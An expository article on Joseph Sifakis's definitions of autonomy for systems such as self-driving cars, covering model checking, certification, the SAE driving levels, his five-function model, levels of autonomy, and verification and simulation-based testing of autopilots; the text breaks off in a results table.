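# Joseph Sifakis's architectural characterization of autonomous systems

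## Automation, verification and Sifakis's first definition of autonomy, to mid-2018

An autonomous system is a machine, or a group of machines, that pursues goals in changing surroundings without a person at the controls. Driverless cars and self-managing power grids are the usual examples. Automatic devices are much older, and the boundary between automation and autonomy is not obvious. A thermostat runs for years without anyone touching it, yet few engineers would call it autonomous. In November 2018 the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, proposed to distinguish the two by architecture, according to which of five functions (perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation) a system performs for itself. Five months earlier, *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) had given a first and looser definition. The Internet of Things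 (IoT) is the networking of everyday and industrial devices.

Sifakis, who founded the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, shared the 2007 Turing Award with Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson for their work on model checking. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Computer sciences professor wins highest honor in the field* (2008), the three turned model checking from a theoretical technique into a practical way of finding errors in hardware and software.

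### Model checking

A model checker is a program that checks whether a model of a system satisfies a given property. The model consists of a finite set of states and the steps between them. The property is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time that use terms such as "always" and "eventually". The program searches the states and either reports that the property holds or produces a run of the system that violates it. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that people previously proved programs correct by hand, which worked for small programs but became hopeless for large ones.

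Suppose two traffic lights, A and B, control a crossing of two streets. Each is red or green, so the pair has four conceivable states. The controller starts with both red and can turn either light green, after which its only move is to turn that light red again. The requirement is G ¬(green_A ∧ green_B), meaning "always, not both green". (Emerson uses the same formula for two processes that must never enter a critical section together.) The checker starts at red–red and reaches green–red and red–green. Both lead only back to red–red, so the search ends without reaching green–green, and the property holds.

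If each light has its own controller, which checks that the other light is red and a moment later turns its own light green, the search finds a bad run. A's controller checks, B's controller checks, A turns green, and then B turns green. Such a run is a counterexample, and Clarke reports that some people use model checking just for the counterexamples.

Both results are about the model. Suppose the first controller, the correct one, runs a real crossing where a relay sticks and light A stays green after the command to turn red. The controller then turns B green, and cars collide. The proof is correct, but the model has no state for a stuck relay. This is why Sifakis, in his part of the 2009 lecture, demanded faithful models, meaning that any property verified for the model also holds for the real system. The June 2018 paper reverses the condition, so that whatever holds for the real system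 should also hold for the model. This is probably a slip, because the model without the relay fault meets the reversed condition but leaves out the collision. Anything that is always true at the real crossing is also always true in that model.

Size is the better-known difficulty. A system of n parts with m states each can have mⁿ states, so twenty two-colour lights have about a million, roughly the number Emerson considered manageable by listing states one at a time. Clarke and colleagues report that compact representations later made it possible to check some designs with more than 10¹²⁰ states. Faster search doesn't solve the problem with the relay, though. In 2009 Sifakis wrote that nobody yet knew how to build faithful models of hardware and software together at the level of detail available for either one alone. A model of a car would also have to include brakes, tyres and other drivers.

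### Certification before use

Safety-critical industries already had standards for certifying their systems, such as ISO 26262 for the electronics of road vehicles and DO-178B for aircraft software. Sifakis describes these standards as requiring conclusive evidence, before a product enters service, that it can cope with any type of critical mishap. The evidence must show that the system is trustworthy, by which he means that it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. He concedes that certification cannot guarantee the absence of bugs. It lets an authority check the quality of the development process, and it provides model-based guarantees about mishaps the designers could predict.

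The certificate applies to a fixed design. Aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated fifty years of production, because an aircraft with a new chip would count as a different product. Sifakis contrasts this with Tesla's monthly software updates, which in his view break the rules for critical systems.

His paper also gives rough failure rates, without citing a source for them. An aircraft's failure rate should be about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous running. For a rocket the rate is around 10⁻⁶, or once in 114 years. Best-effort systems, which aim for good average service without worst-case guarantees, may do no better than 10⁻⁴, or about once every fourteen months. Sifakis says that multiplying reliability by some factor may raise development costs exponentially, and that increasing a system's size has a similar effect. He puts the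 practical limit for full critical-system treatment at some hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

This regime largely did not cover self-driving cars. Sifakis complained in 2018 that toasters needed certification by an independent laboratory while manufacturers certified their own robot cars. His description fits the United States better than Europe, where authorities approve vehicle types before sale. He also wrote that standards for autonomous systems did not exist. China has since released a mandatory national standard on the safety of autonomous driving systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

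### The levels of driving automation

The car industry did have a scale for automation. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, first issued its document J3016 in 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), replaced the short descriptions of the levels in September. The level names below come from the previous edition (2021), and the nicknames come from the table Sifakis printed in 2018.

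| Level | Name (2021) | What the 2026 description amounts to | Nickname in Sifakis's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No driving automation | none |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system supports steering or speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed | "hands on" |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system supports both steering and speed; the driver's duties are the same as at Level 1 | "hands off" |
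| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions; a human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction | "eyes off" |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions; no human driving is necessary to mitigate risk | "mind off" |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives under all conditions in which humans can drive | "steering wheel optional" |

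SAE International warns that these descriptions are not the definitions. The definitions are based on the roles that the human, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle each have in the driving task, and on who takes over when something goes wrong. A role is what someone is meant to do under the design, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town.

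The nickname "hands off" obscures the continual supervision that Level 2 requires. Sifakis's example of Level 5, a robotic taxi, fits Level 4 if the taxi serves only one city. He headed his table "SAE vehicle autonomy levels", but the 2021 edition of J3016 uses the term "driving automation" throughout and lists "autonomous" as deprecated. J3016 divides the work of driving between person and machine. It was never meant as a general account of autonomy, and it does not cover power grids or chess programs.

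### The "self-" words

A more general vocabulary came from autonomic computing, a programme IBM launched in 2001 and named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the body without conscious effort. IBM wanted computer systems to manage themselves, and described them with words such as self-configuration, self-healing, self-optimization and self-protection. By late 2018 the list had grown, and Sifakis counted eleven such terms, including self-awareness, self-creation and self-description. He dismissed them as poorly understood words that obscured the debate about what autonomy is.

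He argued the point in detail for only one of the terms, self-organization. An ordinary distributed system whose parts follow fixed controllers and exchange unambiguous messages counts as self-organizing if it can switch between several modes of coordination, although no part of it has to interpret a situation or choose a goal. So self-organization cannot be what makes a system autonomous. Sifakis said that similar arguments apply to the other terms but did not give them. He also used "self-adaptation" for the fifth function of his own model, so he can hardly have objected to the prefix itself, and he wanted each term to refer to a definite function.

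### The definition of June 2018

The June paper grew out of concern about the industrial Internet of Things, in which machines in transport systems, power grids and medical services respond to one another in fast closed loops that exclude people. Sifakis called an agent (a service or a system) autonomous if it can achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention, adapting as its environment changes. He distinguished three aspects of autonomy. Autonomy of decision is choosing among possible goals, as when a car gives up its schedule to let an ambulance pass. Autonomy of operation is planning the actions that achieve the chosen goal, in this case moving to the kerb. Autonomy of adaptation is the system changing its own behaviour, as when the car learns that the road has become slippery and leaves more distance to the vehicle ahead.

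How autonomous a system is was a separate matter, and for that he proposed a product:

degree of autonomy = complexity of the environment × complexity of the mission × absence of human intervention

Multiplying the factors makes sense up to a point, because the product is close to zero whenever one factor is. A thermostat needs no human, but its environment and mission are trivial. A remote-controlled robot in a collapsed building has a hard environment and mission, but a human makes the decisions. Both rightly score low. The SAE levels show that the factors can change separately. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 removes the standby human, and the step from Level 4 to Level 5 removes the limits on the environment.

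However, the formula cannot be used to measure autonomy, because Sifakis gave no units for any factor. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a driverless shuttle in a fenced district might get 0.5 for environment, 0.8 for mission and 1 for absence of humans, which makes 0.4. A car that can drive almost anywhere but keeps a driver on call might get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which makes 0.36, so the shuttle ranks higher. Squaring the environment scores keeps the environments in the same order of difficulty, but it lowers the shuttle to 0.2 and the car only to about 0.32, so the car now ranks higher. The ranking is the same on every scale only when one system scores at least as high as the other on all three factors.

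The factors were more useful to Sifakis as a research agenda. For hard environments, he wanted components that tightly integrate computing with physical machinery. For hard missions, he wanted architectures that can reorganize themselves while running, as when cars form and break up a platoon. He proposed adaptive control to compensate for the absence of a human operator.

### Why proof in advance gives way to adaptation

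The case for adaptive control starts from the loss of the human operator. Designers of critical systems analyse the dangerous situations they can foresee, build in responses to the ones the machine can handle, and leave all the others to operators. Without an operator, nobody handles those other situations. Sifakis thought it impossible to foresee every dangerous situation for a system as open as a car, even where the intended degree of automation is no higher than an aircraft's. Trying to do so is also wasteful, because designers reserve resources for the worst case of every hazard they identify.

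Prediction is difficult even inside the computer. To guarantee that a task finishes on time, an engineer needs to know its worst-case execution time. On a multicore chip, that time includes waiting for shared resources. The wait depends on how the engineer has assigned tasks to cores, but choosing a good assignment requires knowing the execution times. Simple systems avoid this circular dependency. For example, the flight-control software of most Airbus types runs directly on the hardware.

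Although Sifakis was a founder of model checking, he concluded from this that designers must give up trying to guarantee trustworthiness at design time. He went further, writing that formal methods had failed to make computing a mature engineering discipline and that engineers should verify small systems where the cost is bearable. One can accept his premises but reject his conclusion about design-time guarantees for restricted environments. For example, designers can plausibly list every hazard that a shuttle on a closed track would meet. Such a shuttle is less autonomous by Sifakis's own formula, so this objection limits his claim to open environments but does not refute it there.

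An adaptive controller monitors the running system and, when it detects a mishap, steers the system away from the worst consequences. It has three functions. Objective management uses a predictive model of the system to choose the best objective for the present state. Planning determines how to achieve that objective. Learning keeps the controller's information current and re-estimates the parameters used to choose objectives. These functions cover most of the later five-function model, in which perceiving the environment and modelling it are also separate functions.

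Sifakis and colleagues had applied the idea to systems that mix critical and best-effort services. Their controller held provably sufficient resources, met the critical needs first and used the rest to improve quality. The result holds for computing resources, but it is weak evidence about traffic, where no one can prove in advance how much room or time will be enough.

### Knowledge-based design

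The last part of the June paper proposes building adaptation into the whole design instead of attaching a controller to a finished system. Sifakis called this knowledge-based design. He defined knowledge as truthful information that helps someone understand or predict a situation or solve a problem, and he graded it by how secure it is. Theorems are the most secure, while scientific laws can turn out to be false. Empirical knowledge, which includes most of what machine learning produces, is justified only by its usefulness.

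Engineers know some of a system's properties before it runs, either because they have verified them or because the properties follow from components and patterns already known to be correct. Monitoring and learning add more knowledge during operation. Sifakis based his three-layer architecture on this distinction. The top layer stores both kinds of knowledge and keeps the second up to date. The middle layer uses this knowledge, with a predictive model, to manage objectives and resources. The bottom layer contains the basic mechanisms of execution and coordination, whose correctness he still wanted to establish at design time. Designers keep a record of which properties they have guaranteed and which the running system must monitor and, if necessary, enforce.

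This changes what "correct" means. The old standard required every state the system can reach to be trustworthy. Sifakis also allowed flawed but non-fatal states, from which the system can recover in time by detecting the fault, isolating it and repairing its effects. A system is correct if every state it reaches is either trustworthy or non-fatal. At the crossing, if light A sticks on green while B is red, the state is non-fatal provided that a sensor reports A's real colour and the controller holds B at red. The state is fatal if both lights are green and traffic is moving.

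The word "timely" is important in this definition because choosing an objective and planning for it take computing time. Sifakis remarked that a crude, fast response is often better than a refined, slow one. But someone also has to show that the sensor will notice the stuck lamp and that B will stay red long enough. These are again claims about how a system will behave in its environment, and showing them requires a faithful model. Adaptation reduces what must be proved in advance but does not eliminate it. The paper leaves open how to divide the work between proof and monitoring, and how to build such an architecture without an unacceptable loss of speed.

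## The five functions and the levels of autonomy, 2018–2019

Sifakis posted *Autonomous Systems* online on 26 November 2018. Springer published it in 2019 in a book of essays for the computer scientist Rocco De Nicola's 65th birthday, according to the book's entry in the dblp computer science bibliography, *65th Birthday* (2019). The core of the definition hardly changed from June. An autonomous agent still has to reach its goals without human help while its surroundings change. An agent is a component that computes, observes part of its environment and acts on it. Objects, such as a ball or a heater, are physical components that do not compute.

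Sifakis added an account of how an agent achieves autonomy, dividing the capacity into five functions. Perception extracts relevant information from sensor data, and reflection uses it to build and update a model of the environment. Goal management chooses which goals to pursue in the current situation, and planning computes the actions to achieve them. Self-adaptation supervises the other functions and changes goals or parameters when circumstances change.

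### From the thermostat to the car

Sifakis introduced the functions by comparing five machines, and he condensed the comparison into a table for a talk in Milan in July 2019. The version below combines the original comparison with the table.

| System | Environment | Input | How it meets its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room and a heater | Temperature, state of the heater | A fixed controller with two modes and one goal |
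| Train shuttle | Cars, passengers, equipment | Numbers for position, speed and equipment state | A fixed controller for safety; commands computed on the way for load and comfort |
| Chess robot | Board, pieces, opponent | Still images of the board | Planning during the game, with stored knowledge and changing sub-goals |
| Soccer robot | Players, ball, field | Moving images | The same under strict time limits, with knowledge gained during play |
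| Self-driving car | Vehicles, obstacles, traffic and communication equipment | Data from several kinds of sensors | The same, but other agents come and go unpredictably and traffic rules are hard to formalize |

Sifakis classed a thermostat as automated but not autonomous, even though nobody operates it, because it has a single goal and a temperature reading needs no interpretation. Its designer has also fixed every response in advance, for example turning the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. He added that its environment is fully observable and controllable. That overstates the control, since a room loses heat whatever the thermostat does.

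No designer can write down a reply to every chess position, so the robot has to work out its moves during the game. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a distinction between static controllers, whose interactions with the environment designers can work out beforehand, and dynamic ones, which have to adapt to the other side's moves. The train shuttle has some features of each, and Sifakis did not say which kind it is.

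### One car, five functions

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) illustrates the model with a car approaching a crossing where there are three other vehicles, a pedestrian and a traffic light.

Perception turns images and signals into a list of things, such as three vehicles, a pedestrian and a light, with their positions and speeds. This requires the concepts "car", "pedestrian" and "light", which the agent stores in its Knowledge Repository. Designers fill part of the repository beforehand with types of agents and objects, their typical behaviour, maps, goals and methods. Monitoring and learning add to it while the car is driving.

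Reflection then builds a model of the scene, which has to cover what each vehicle could do next as well as what it is doing now. If the repository contains the top speed and acceleration of a certain type of car, the model can set limits on where a car of that type might be in two seconds.

The next two functions, goal management and planning, together form the Decision module. This is why the paper's abstract lists five modules, while its detailed description has four and a repository. The goal manager selects goals that are compatible with each other in the current situation. Critical goals, such as avoiding collisions, take priority over best-effort goals, such as saving fuel. If the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the manager drops the goal of getting through before the light changes, because it is no longer compatible with avoiding a collision. The planner then computes the braking and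 steering.

Self-adaptation monitors all this. When rain makes the road slippery, it changes the estimated braking distance used to choose goals. When an ambulance approaches, it adds the goal of clearing the lane. In the 2018 paper, it directs the goal manager only by changing parameters or goals. Sifakis and Harel later called the function "knowledge management".

The cycle then starts again. Sifakis and Harel suggest that safe driving needs a cycle of about a tenth of a second, or 18,000 cycles in half an hour. Most plans therefore continue from one cycle to the next, and any new goal must be compatible with those still in progress.

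### Finding a plan the environment cannot spoil

The planner treats the environment model as a set of states connected by two kinds of actions. The agent chooses the controllable ones, and the environment performs the uncontrollable ones. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, still explains the distinction with a car that controls its speed and steering but not the weather or other drivers.

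Suppose the car is behind a lorry on a country road. Its goals are never to reach Bad (a collision) and eventually to reach Target (the next town). The model contains these actions:

- From Start, the car can pull out to overtake, which leads to A, or stay behind the lorry, which leads to B.
- At A, the environment can force Bad, because a vehicle may come round the bend.
- At B, the car can drive on to Target, but the environment can also move it to C, where another car has cut in.
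- At C, the car can still drive on to Target.

The method first deletes Bad. It then deletes every state from which an uncontrollable action leads to a deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more such states to delete. This removes A, because the environment can turn it into Bad and the car cannot prevent this. Start, B, C and Target remain. The only uncontrollable action among them leads from B to C, so the environment cannot push the car out of this safe set. The car can reach Target from B, or from C if the other car cuts in, so the plan must choose B. The plan is a tree rather than a single route because it needs a response to each action the environment might take.

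The method would rule out A even if A offered a shortcut to Target, because the goal is *never* to reach Bad, however unlikely the oncoming vehicle is.

Sifakis's rule requires a set of states that excludes Bad, that the environment cannot move the car out of, and within which the car can reach Target by suitable choices. This is enough here, but it doesn't always guarantee that the car reaches Target. If the environment could also move the car from C back to B, the set would still meet the rule, but the car might go back and forth between B and C forever. To guarantee arrival, we would also have to assume that the car eventually gets to make its own move.

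Unlike model checking, which looks for a bad run, this method looks for choices that prevent every bad run. For a finite model, algorithms can find all the plans that meet the goals. For an infinite or very complex model, there may be no plan, and in practice the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, using heuristics and ready-made plan skeletons. As in model checking, the result holds only for the model, so A will appear safe if reflection leaves out the oncoming vehicle.

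### Agents and objects in motifs

To model traffic, the car also needs to describe how other agents are organized. Sifakis's system model places agents and objects on maps, which are graphs of connected positions. The map for a lift is a line of floors, and the map for chess is the board. A motif is a group of agents and objects that share a map and a set of coordination rules. All vehicles on a stretch of motorway belong to a road motif. Those that closely follow a leader at the same speed also belong to a platoon motif, and a car can join or leave the platoon while driving.

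Here is one of his interaction rules, slightly simplified, where @(a) is the position of vehicle a:

if distance(@(a), @(b)) < l, then a and b exchange speeds

Two vehicles less than a distance l apart thus exchange their speeds. Other rules move components, create or delete them, or change the map.

The car's reflection function uses the same vocabulary. When a platoon forms ahead, the function adds a platoon motif to the car's model. The car cannot properly model a traffic arrangement that matches no pattern in its repository.

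### Autonomic complexity

Sifakis used the functions to explain what makes autonomous systems hard to build. He called the difficulty that comes from the functions themselves "autonomic complexity" and named five sources of it.

| Source | What makes it hard | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The data are ambiguous, noisy or plentiful, and the agent must interpret them in time | A plastic bag that looks like a rock |
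| Lack of observability and controllability | The agent knows and influences only part of its environment, so its model is incomplete | A child behind a parked van |
| Goal management | The agent must find a largest possible set of compatible goals | Keeping to a schedule while letting an ambulance pass |
| Planning | Some goals are harder than others, and the environment model may be complex | Merging into dense traffic |
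| Adaptation | The environment is uncertain because of changing loads, movement, failures and attacks | A sensor that fails in heavy rain |

A self-driving car faces all of these kinds of complexity. According to Sifakis, a chess robot faces only the complexity of goals and planning, because it can see the whole board and the rules are fixed. A program can therefore plan better at chess than any human without being any closer to driving a car.

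Sifakis distinguished two other kinds of complexity. Design complexity is the difficulty of building a system out of components, whether or not they are autonomous. It grows with how intricately each agent interacts with its surroundings, from programs that turn an input into an output to agents that control physical machinery. It also grows with the complexity of the architecture, from fixed controllers in a smart building to cars that keep forming and leaving motifs. Implementation complexity concerns where the running system makes decisions and keeps its data, whether in one shared memory, in separate places, or in agents that can only send each other messages.

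### Levels of autonomy

Few systems perform all five functions without help. Sifakis defined the level of autonomy by how much of each function is performed by the machine and how much by a human. He drew this as five axes, each running from human-assisted to machine-empowered. A system becomes more autonomous when a machine takes over more of any function from a human, and it is fully autonomous when the machine performs all five. He did not number the levels or explain how to measure a position on an axis.

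What he did claim is that the model implies a partial order for agents with identical goals. In a partial order, some pairs cannot be ranked. One agent is at least as autonomous as another if it is at least as far along on every axis. Take two cars that drive passengers from the same airport to the same hotel:

- Car X recognizes everything around it by itself, but a remote operator decides whether it should overtake, wait or turn back.
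- Car Y makes those decisions itself, but asks a remote operator to identify objects it does not recognize.

X is ahead on perception and Y on goal management, so if they are equal in everything else, neither is more autonomous overall. A car that did both by itself would rank above X and Y. This method avoids the problem with the June formula, where the ranking of two systems could depend on the choice of scale, but many questions about which system is more autonomous then have no answer. Sifakis later added a comparison based on the richness of an agent's goals, under which a car that can handle intersections is more autonomous than one that only keeps its lane.

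The SAE levels rank every driving feature on a single scale. Sifakis used them to illustrate his own levels, with Level 5 as full autonomy, but they fit poorly. Within its permitted area, a Level 4 car may already perform all five functions without a human. Level 5 extends the conditions in which the car can drive, which changes its environment and possible missions but not its position on the axes. In *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos put Levels 4 and 5 in the same top category for a similar reason.

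Their own scale has four levels, based on how often a system needs input from its user: always, from time to time, only up to some moment, or never. For the systems in between, they compute the share of time steps without input. A system that needs help every second minute scores 0.5, and one that needs help once in a million minutes (about 1.9 years) scores 0.999999. Unlike Sifakis's axes, this share can be measured. But they concede that an alarm clock technically belongs in one of the two highest categories, and this is a good argument for asking which functions a machine performs. They do not cite Sifakis, so their scale is a rival to his rather than a criticism of it.

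*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for software that uses AI models to carry out tasks. The levels are named after the user's role, and the paper illustrates them with a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI.

1. Operator: the user plans and does the work, while the agent suggests search queries or summarizes reports on request.
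2. Collaborator: both plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and works over long periods and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it needs permission in specified risky situations.
5. Observer: the user can only monitor.

The wording for the last two follows *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a risk scheme that adopts these levels.

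Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and environment. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it ask before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it works all day without supervision. The calculator agent looks more like the thermostat by Sifakis's standard, since it has little to interpret and no goals to choose between. The two schemes would agree more about a robot described in *Physical AI* (2026), which plans its own route but needs authorization for a safety-critical manipulation. Feng and colleagues would call its user an approver, and Sifakis's axes would also show that the human keeps part of the decision-making while the machine does the perceiving.

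### Are the functions independent, and is one enough?

Sifakis called the five functions "orthogonal" and "independent", and Sifakis and Harel repeated in 2022 that they are mutually independent. Taken literally, this is wrong, because reflection depends on perception's output and planning depends on reflection's model. If perception mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, even a perfect planner will produce a dangerous plan.

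In 2025, Sifakis and colleagues gave the word a narrower and more defensible meaning: the functions do not overlap, and a designer can leave out those that a system does not need. A chess program that receives moves as text, for example, needs almost no perception. But driving requires perception, so a designer who removes it from the machine has to assign it to a human, who cannot supply a new description of the traffic ten times a second. Some combinations on the five axes are therefore possible in theory but unworkable in a car.

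The claim that the five functions do not overlap is doubtful in some cases. Self-adaptation can add and remove goals, which is close to goal management. In 2018 Sifakis treated uncertainty about the environment as a difficulty of adaptation, but in 2022 he and Harel treated it as a difficulty of reflection. The division into five functions is useful, but engineers can't assess each function separately and add up the results.

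The other doubtful claim, that using one of the functions is enough to make an agent autonomous, comes from a sentence in the 2018 paper that describes an autonomous agent as using "at least one" of them. Strictly, the sentence gives only a necessary condition, so an agent that uses none of the functions, like the thermostat, is not autonomous. If the condition were also sufficient, a door camera that recognizes faces and unlocks for those on a list would count as autonomous because it performs perception, even though its response is as fixed as the thermostat's.

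A year later, in *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) counted behaviour as autonomous only if a system embodies all five functions with little or no intervention from humans or other systems. This definition excludes the door camera and probably most chess programs. It doesn't specify how much intervention counts as "little". Under it, the lower levels of autonomy measure how far a system is from being autonomous.

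Miadowicz, Maldonado Quinto and Felderer (2024) reviewed the literature in *Self-X Characterization of Autonomous Systems* and found broad agreement that an autonomous system achieves its goals in an uncertain environment with minimal or no human influence. They found disagreement about whether it must be able to learn and whether it must be completely independent of humans. Sifakis's general definition is close to the common view, but he takes a position on learning by including it in his list of functions as part of self-adaptation.

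Sifakis has since adapted the list in the 2025 architecture he developed with engineers at Huawei for telecommunication networks. It keeps perception, reflection, goal management and planning, but replaces self-adaptation with modules that detect threats to the agent's purpose and choose new goals in response. It also adds modules for dealing with humans and other agents.

A deeper disagreement is whether a definition of autonomy should include the functions at all. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis defines autonomy by a system's ability to achieve goals under uncertainty and deliberately leaves out the means, such as sensing and feedback. The difference matters for autopilots built as a single neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory. Under Antsaklis's definition, an engineer can judge such an autopilot by how well the car copes. Sifakis wanted autonomy to depend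 on functions and not on any particular technique, so the network can also qualify under his definition. But it has no separate goal manager to inspect, so the engineer has to infer from the car's driving whether it manages goals.

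## Where trustworthiness is hardest to establish, 2018–2025

Judging an autopilot only by its driving is a serious problem when someone has to vouch for its safety. Sifakis described two steps that engineers use to establish the safety of critical systems. First, they prove that a model of the system meets its critical goals when sensors, hardware and surroundings all behave as assumed (its nominal behaviour). Then they deal with the events that break those assumptions. He thought both steps could in principle be extended to autonomous systems, but that nobody was close to doing it.

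### Proving nominal behaviour

For a self-driving car, the proof would assume that perception never errs and concentrate on reflection and decision-making. It would have to show that the car's rules for speed and distance prevent collisions, given a correct list of the surrounding vehicles. Sifakis wanted to divide this work by motif, so that engineers would prove the rules for overtaking separately from those for platoons, then prove that both still work when combined.

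Sifakis named three obstacles. One is that people state goals in broad terms, such as "drive safely", which someone has to turn into conditions a program can check. Harel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that replaces a cleaner. Even if its developers specified where to sweep, which kinds of dirt to remove or how the floor should look afterwards, they would still have to say whether the robot may unplug a device in its way.

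Another obstacle is the lack of faithful models that cover software and machinery together, the same problem as with the stuck relay at the crossing. The last obstacle is machine learning. A neural network trained on examples of overheating contains no rule that an engineer can check, such as one requiring a switch to close at 80 degrees, so Sifakis treats it as a black box.

The assumption of flawless perception makes this last difficulty worse. Cars usually perceive with neural networks, so the proof assumes that the component engineers can prove least about works correctly. If perception misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the car then hits it, the car as a whole has a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, however good the proof about planning is. Sifakis expected a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour from best-effort systems.

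### Recovering from harmful events

In the second step, engineers list the harmful events and, for each one, build a mechanism that detects it, isolates it and recovers from it. For example, three computers may calculate the same command and outvote any one that disagrees. A single fault then leaves the system in a non-fatal state.

To show why this breaks down for cars, Sifakis printed a US government list of 37 situations that precede 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. (He dated the list to April 2017, but it came out in 2007.) The list is short enough to work through, but its entries are very broad. "Vehicle failure" is a single entry, although a burst tyre and failed brakes need different responses, and the right response also depends on conditions such as a bend ahead or a lorry behind. The list also describes crashes by human drivers, so it is a poor guide to mistakes that only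 a machine would make.

Sifakis and Harel later cited a catalogue of 176 hazards for autonomous vehicles. Those hazards form 15,400 possible pairs, not counting variations in speed, weather or road layout.

Sifakis concluded that engineers should describe harmful events symbolically and conservatively instead of listing them. A condition such as "the car's stopping distance is longer than the stretch of road it can see is clear" covers fog, a hidden bend and worn brakes. An adaptive controller of the kind he proposed in June 2018 would then manage the car's resources as a whole, if it could decide in time.

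### Common sense and new goals

The 2018 paper also names three barriers between machine autonomy and human autonomy. First, people think in concepts, which a machine has to connect to masses of sensor data and to motor commands. For example, it has to turn an instruction to leave the planned path to avoid an obstacle into a set of steering angles. Second, people rely on common-sense knowledge that nobody could write down in full, such as that parents are older than their children. Third, people can make sense of situations they have never met before and set themselves new goals.

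The common-sense barrier has since shrunk the most. Large language models easily answer questions about apples and parents, but this does not make them reliable at driving.

Sifakis and Harel wrote that most of the complexity comes from low confidence in perception and from unpredictable surroundings. They used this to explain why Level 4 is so much easier than Level 5: a restricted area is more predictable, and its operators can install equipment to help the car perceive. Sifakis did not rank the five functions by how hard they are to make trustworthy.

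### Combining written rules with learned components

Harel and colleagues called for a shared engineering foundation for autonomous systems, covering ways to specify and simulate behaviour and to combine model-based components with learned ones. Engineers write the rules of model-based components and can check them, while learned components get their behaviour from data. In a hybrid car, a neural network would read the speed sign and a written rule would keep the car below the limit. A written rule might also keep the car in a well-marked lane, while a learned component would handle a road covered in sand. But the car also needs a component to decide whether the road is sandy, and designers have to choose a method for that component too.

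One way Sifakis and Harel developed the hybrid was through what they call relative verification, in which engineers prove the written parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. They concede that this first requires a definition of correctness for a learned part, presumably as a probability.

Their other proposal is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks the output of an untrusted system, such as a neural network, while it runs. If the system is about to violate an essential property, the monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted controller until the system recovers. The switch has to come early, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 90 metres to stop, so an alarm at 80 metres is too late. A monitor that relies on the same perception network also shares its blind spots.

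These methods give assurance about parts of a system. For the whole system, Sifakis and Harel saw no feasible alternative to simulation and testing.

### How to set a fair test for an autopilot

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the Carla and LGSVL simulators.

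One mistake is to set tests that no car could pass. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis that attributed 151 of 192 accidents generated by a popular testing tool to the other vehicles. The opposite mistake is to set tests that a careless car can pass. Suppose two cars approach a merge point at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of it at once. If their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres, the tested car passes the test even if it never checks for the other car.

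The researchers therefore calculated the hardest test that a car could still pass. Suppose the tested car is 12 metres from a crossing and moving at 5 metres per second. By accelerating, it can reach the crossing in 2 seconds, at 7 metres per second. Another car is approaching on the priority road at the speed limit of 14 metres per second, and a third car is standing still beyond the crossing. The tested car may wait if it has room to stop. It may go only if both of the other cars are far enough away:

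- minimum distance of the approaching car = time to reach the crossing × speed limit = 2 × 14 = 28 metres
- minimum distance of the stationary car = braking distance from the speed on arrival, say 10 metres from 7 metres per second

The critical test has distances of 28 and 10 metres. Any test with a larger distance, such as 40 and 10, is easier, because every safe way of driving through the critical test is also safe in the easier one.

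In 2024, tests around critical cases revealed accidents, software failures and traffic violations. The accidents happened mainly because autopilots overestimated what the car could do when they switched from waiting to going.

### Results for eight autopilots

The 2025 study added four end-to-end autopilots, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which the same researchers had already examined in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025). The original four are modular, meaning that separate components do separate jobs. All eight faced four types of scenario, and the table uses five labels for their failures:

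- **Transition:** the car drives unsafely near the critical case, where it should switch from waiting to going.
- **Irrational:** the car drives unsafely in an easier case after passing a harder one.
- **Overcautious:** the car waits although it could safely go.
- **Stuck:** from a given starting state, the car never goes, wherever the other cars are.
- **Unsafe:** from a given starting state, the car always fails on safety.

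Percentages are shares of test cases, and fractions are shares of starting states.

| Autopilot | Merge with yield sign | Lane change | Intersection with yield signs | Intersection with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Transition 0.8%, overcautious 12.7% | Transition 29.4%, irrational 3.9% | Transition 55.4% | Transition 27.9% |
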